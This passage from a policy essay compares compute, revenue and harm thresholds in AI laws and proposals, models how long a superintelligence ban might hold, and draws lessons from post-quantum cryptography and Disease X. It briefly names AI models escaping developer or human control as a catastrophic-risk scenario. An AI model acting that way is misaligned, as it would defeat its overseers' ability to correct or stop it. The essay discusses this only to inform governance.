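The AI Act starts with "general-purpose" models, which show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This sounds like a weak definition of AGI, but it includes no comparison with people and covers many existing models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for language models is

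C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of adjustable values in the model, and D the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion values would cross the line after about 17 trillion fragments. A developer can work this out before training starts, so the trigger applies to a model that does not exist yet.

| Law | Main trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
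|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Very large models, including those from companies with little revenue | Dangerous models trained with less, unless the European Commission designates them |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The largest AI companies | Efficient models, and the extra duties for rich laboratories with nothing to sell |
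| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar limits on computation and revenue | Much the same companies | Much the same gaps |

The computation needed to produce a given ability keeps falling. The DeepMind researchers estimate that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years, and a model with that ability would fall below California's threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by giving it better tools. OpenAI wrote in its framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities "without as much training". Another way is to train a small model on the answers of a large one. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models made this way.

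A compute limit could also cover a model that is no help to criminals, such as a weather model trained with 10²⁶ operations. California's law avoids this by covering only models designed for a broad range of outputs, while the EU lets developers argue that, in exceptional cases, a model above the limit poses no systemic risk.

Revenue limits spare university laboratories and small companies heavy paperwork. But they can also exempt a company that has billions of dollars from investors and no customers, such as one that plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence.

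Harm is the most direct of the three measures. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. These thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An accident that killed 200 people could count as a catastrophe in California but fall below the level OpenAI's framework is designed to prevent, though OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms.

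Rules to prevent such an incident must be written before it happens, so California requires large developers to publish a plan for avoiding it and to follow that plan. Developers mostly choose their own capability thresholds. The state can penalise a company for breaking its published promises, but it has less to enforce if the company promises less.

### Keeping a category empty

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is a demand rather than a draft law, and it does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

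Unlike a ban on murder, a ban on superintelligence might be of little use after the first violation. If the first superintelligence could escape human control, punishing its developer might be impossible or pointless. The ban would have to prevent superintelligence from being built, so inspectors would need to look for its precursors. Britain took this approach to human cloning in 2001, when Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, which allowed the police to act before a cloned baby was born.

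AI development has no single step as clear as implanting an embryo. A draft international agreement that MIRI's researchers published in November 2025 uses computation as the main precursor. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would also have to register groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a single unregistered group could not reach the prohibited scale quickly.

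*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, lists no current examples of full AGI or superintelligence. It proposes tiers of rules that get stricter as a system combines more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before training, a system strong in two of them would need to be registered, and one strong in all three would need a safety plan approved by a national authority. Above these tiers, computation would be capped at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system, until countries agreed to lift the cap.

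| Rule or proposal | Training operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Monitoring |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Duties for frontier developers |
| Aguirre's cap | Above 10²⁷ | Prohibition until countries agree to lift it |

MIRI's limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so MIRI's limit would forbid training many models that people already use without disaster. The lower limit leaves more room for error if nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs, but it would sacrifice useful systems and be harder for governments to accept.

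Even a very low limit would become less effective as algorithms improved, so MIRI's draft would also restrict some AI research. Research is harder to detect than a data centre, which inspectors can find by its size and electricity use. Restricting research also interferes with scientific freedom, and a country that suspected its rivals of continuing in secret would have a reason to do the same.

A ban also has to keep working. Suppose there are n groups able to build a superintelligence, and each has a chance q of evading the ban and succeeding in any year. If the chances are independent, the probability that the category is still empty after T years is

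(1 − q)^(nT)

With ten groups and a 1% chance for each, the ban has only about a 13% chance of lasting 20 years. For a 90% chance, the 1% would have to fall to about 0.05%. Supporters can reply that a ban is valuable even if it eventually fails, because researchers could use the delay to learn how to control such a system.

### Quantum computers and Disease X

People in other fields have prepared for things that did not exist, sometimes with more success. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly factor the huge numbers on which much of the world's encryption depends. No publicly known machine can do this yet, but in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited cryptographers to submit replacement methods, and in August 2024 it published the first three finished standards.

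The danger begins before the machine exists, because a spy can copy encrypted files now and read them later. Michele Mosca, a mathematician, expressed the problem as an inequality. If information must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years and a capable quantum computer is z years away, there is trouble when

x + y > z

If medical records must stay private for 25 years and replacing their encryption takes 10, work has to start 35 years before the arrival of a quantum computer that can break the current encryption. A planner can see that waiting is risky without knowing exactly when that computer will arrive.

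NIST could act early because Shor had specified what the machine would do. Cryptographers could test their defences without having the machine, by looking for mathematical weaknesses. In 2022 two researchers broke one candidate, called SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before NIST made it a standard. Passing such tests does not prove that a method is safe against every quantum attack, but the new encryption is useful no matter when the machine arrives or who builds it. NIST also does not sell quantum computers, so it was not writing standards to guard against its own product.

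In 2018, the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases, to stand for a serious epidemic caused by a germ not yet known to cause human disease. Nobody could make a vaccine for it, but researchers could study families of viruses and develop ways to make vaccines quickly. Earlier work on a related coronavirus had shown how to stabilise the protein that many COVID-19 vaccines use. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine of this kind in March 2020, about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

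COVID-19 was arguably the first Disease X. By definition, a disease leaves the category once doctors know about it, so the category becomes empty again and the preparations can continue. The preparations were far from sufficient in 2020. Many countries lacked protective equipment and were slow to test people, and the label did not require any government to act at a particular point.

The cybersecurity threshold resembles the quantum case because its definition describes particular actions, and defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals have a similar model. For superintelligence, nobody has an equivalent of Shor's algorithm, and safeguards that hold against today's models may fail against something much more capable. Governments could still make general preparations, closer to those for Disease X, such as training inspectors, requiring companies to report incidents, and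 practising the shutdown of a data centre. These would also help with an ordinary cyberattack, even if superintelligence never came.

### Who decides, and can they change the rule?

Unlike NIST, which judges encryption that other people design, AI developers often judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, and the company's own bodies oversee these too. Irregular's outside testing is useful because readers can compare its results with OpenAI's verdict, but Irregular could not block the release.

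Aguilera Briones wants public institutions to be able to contest, certify and revise the thresholds they adopt from others, an ability he calls "definitional sovereignty". But developers have the models, the computers and many of the people who understand them. A regulator without all three might have to accept a developer's tests even if it had the legal power to reject them.

Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first find that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The argument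 for such a clause is that one careful company achieves little by stopping if a careless one continues. But the clause also lets the least careful company affect how careful the others are.

People who write rules for AI systems that do not exist yet will get details wrong, so some revision is necessary. OpenAI had to retire several cybersecurity tests once its models scored too high for the results to be informative. Keeping a useless test for the sake of consistency would be worse. But there is a danger that a company will decide a threshold was too strict just when a model reaches it. Aguilera Briones's rule that revisions should apply only to later results would help, and California requires large developers to publish a justification when they make a material change to their plans.

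Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The companies would still be judging themselves as a group and might agree on thresholds that suit all three. But each would have a commercial reason to look for faults in the others' models, and could find them if the body gave it enough access.
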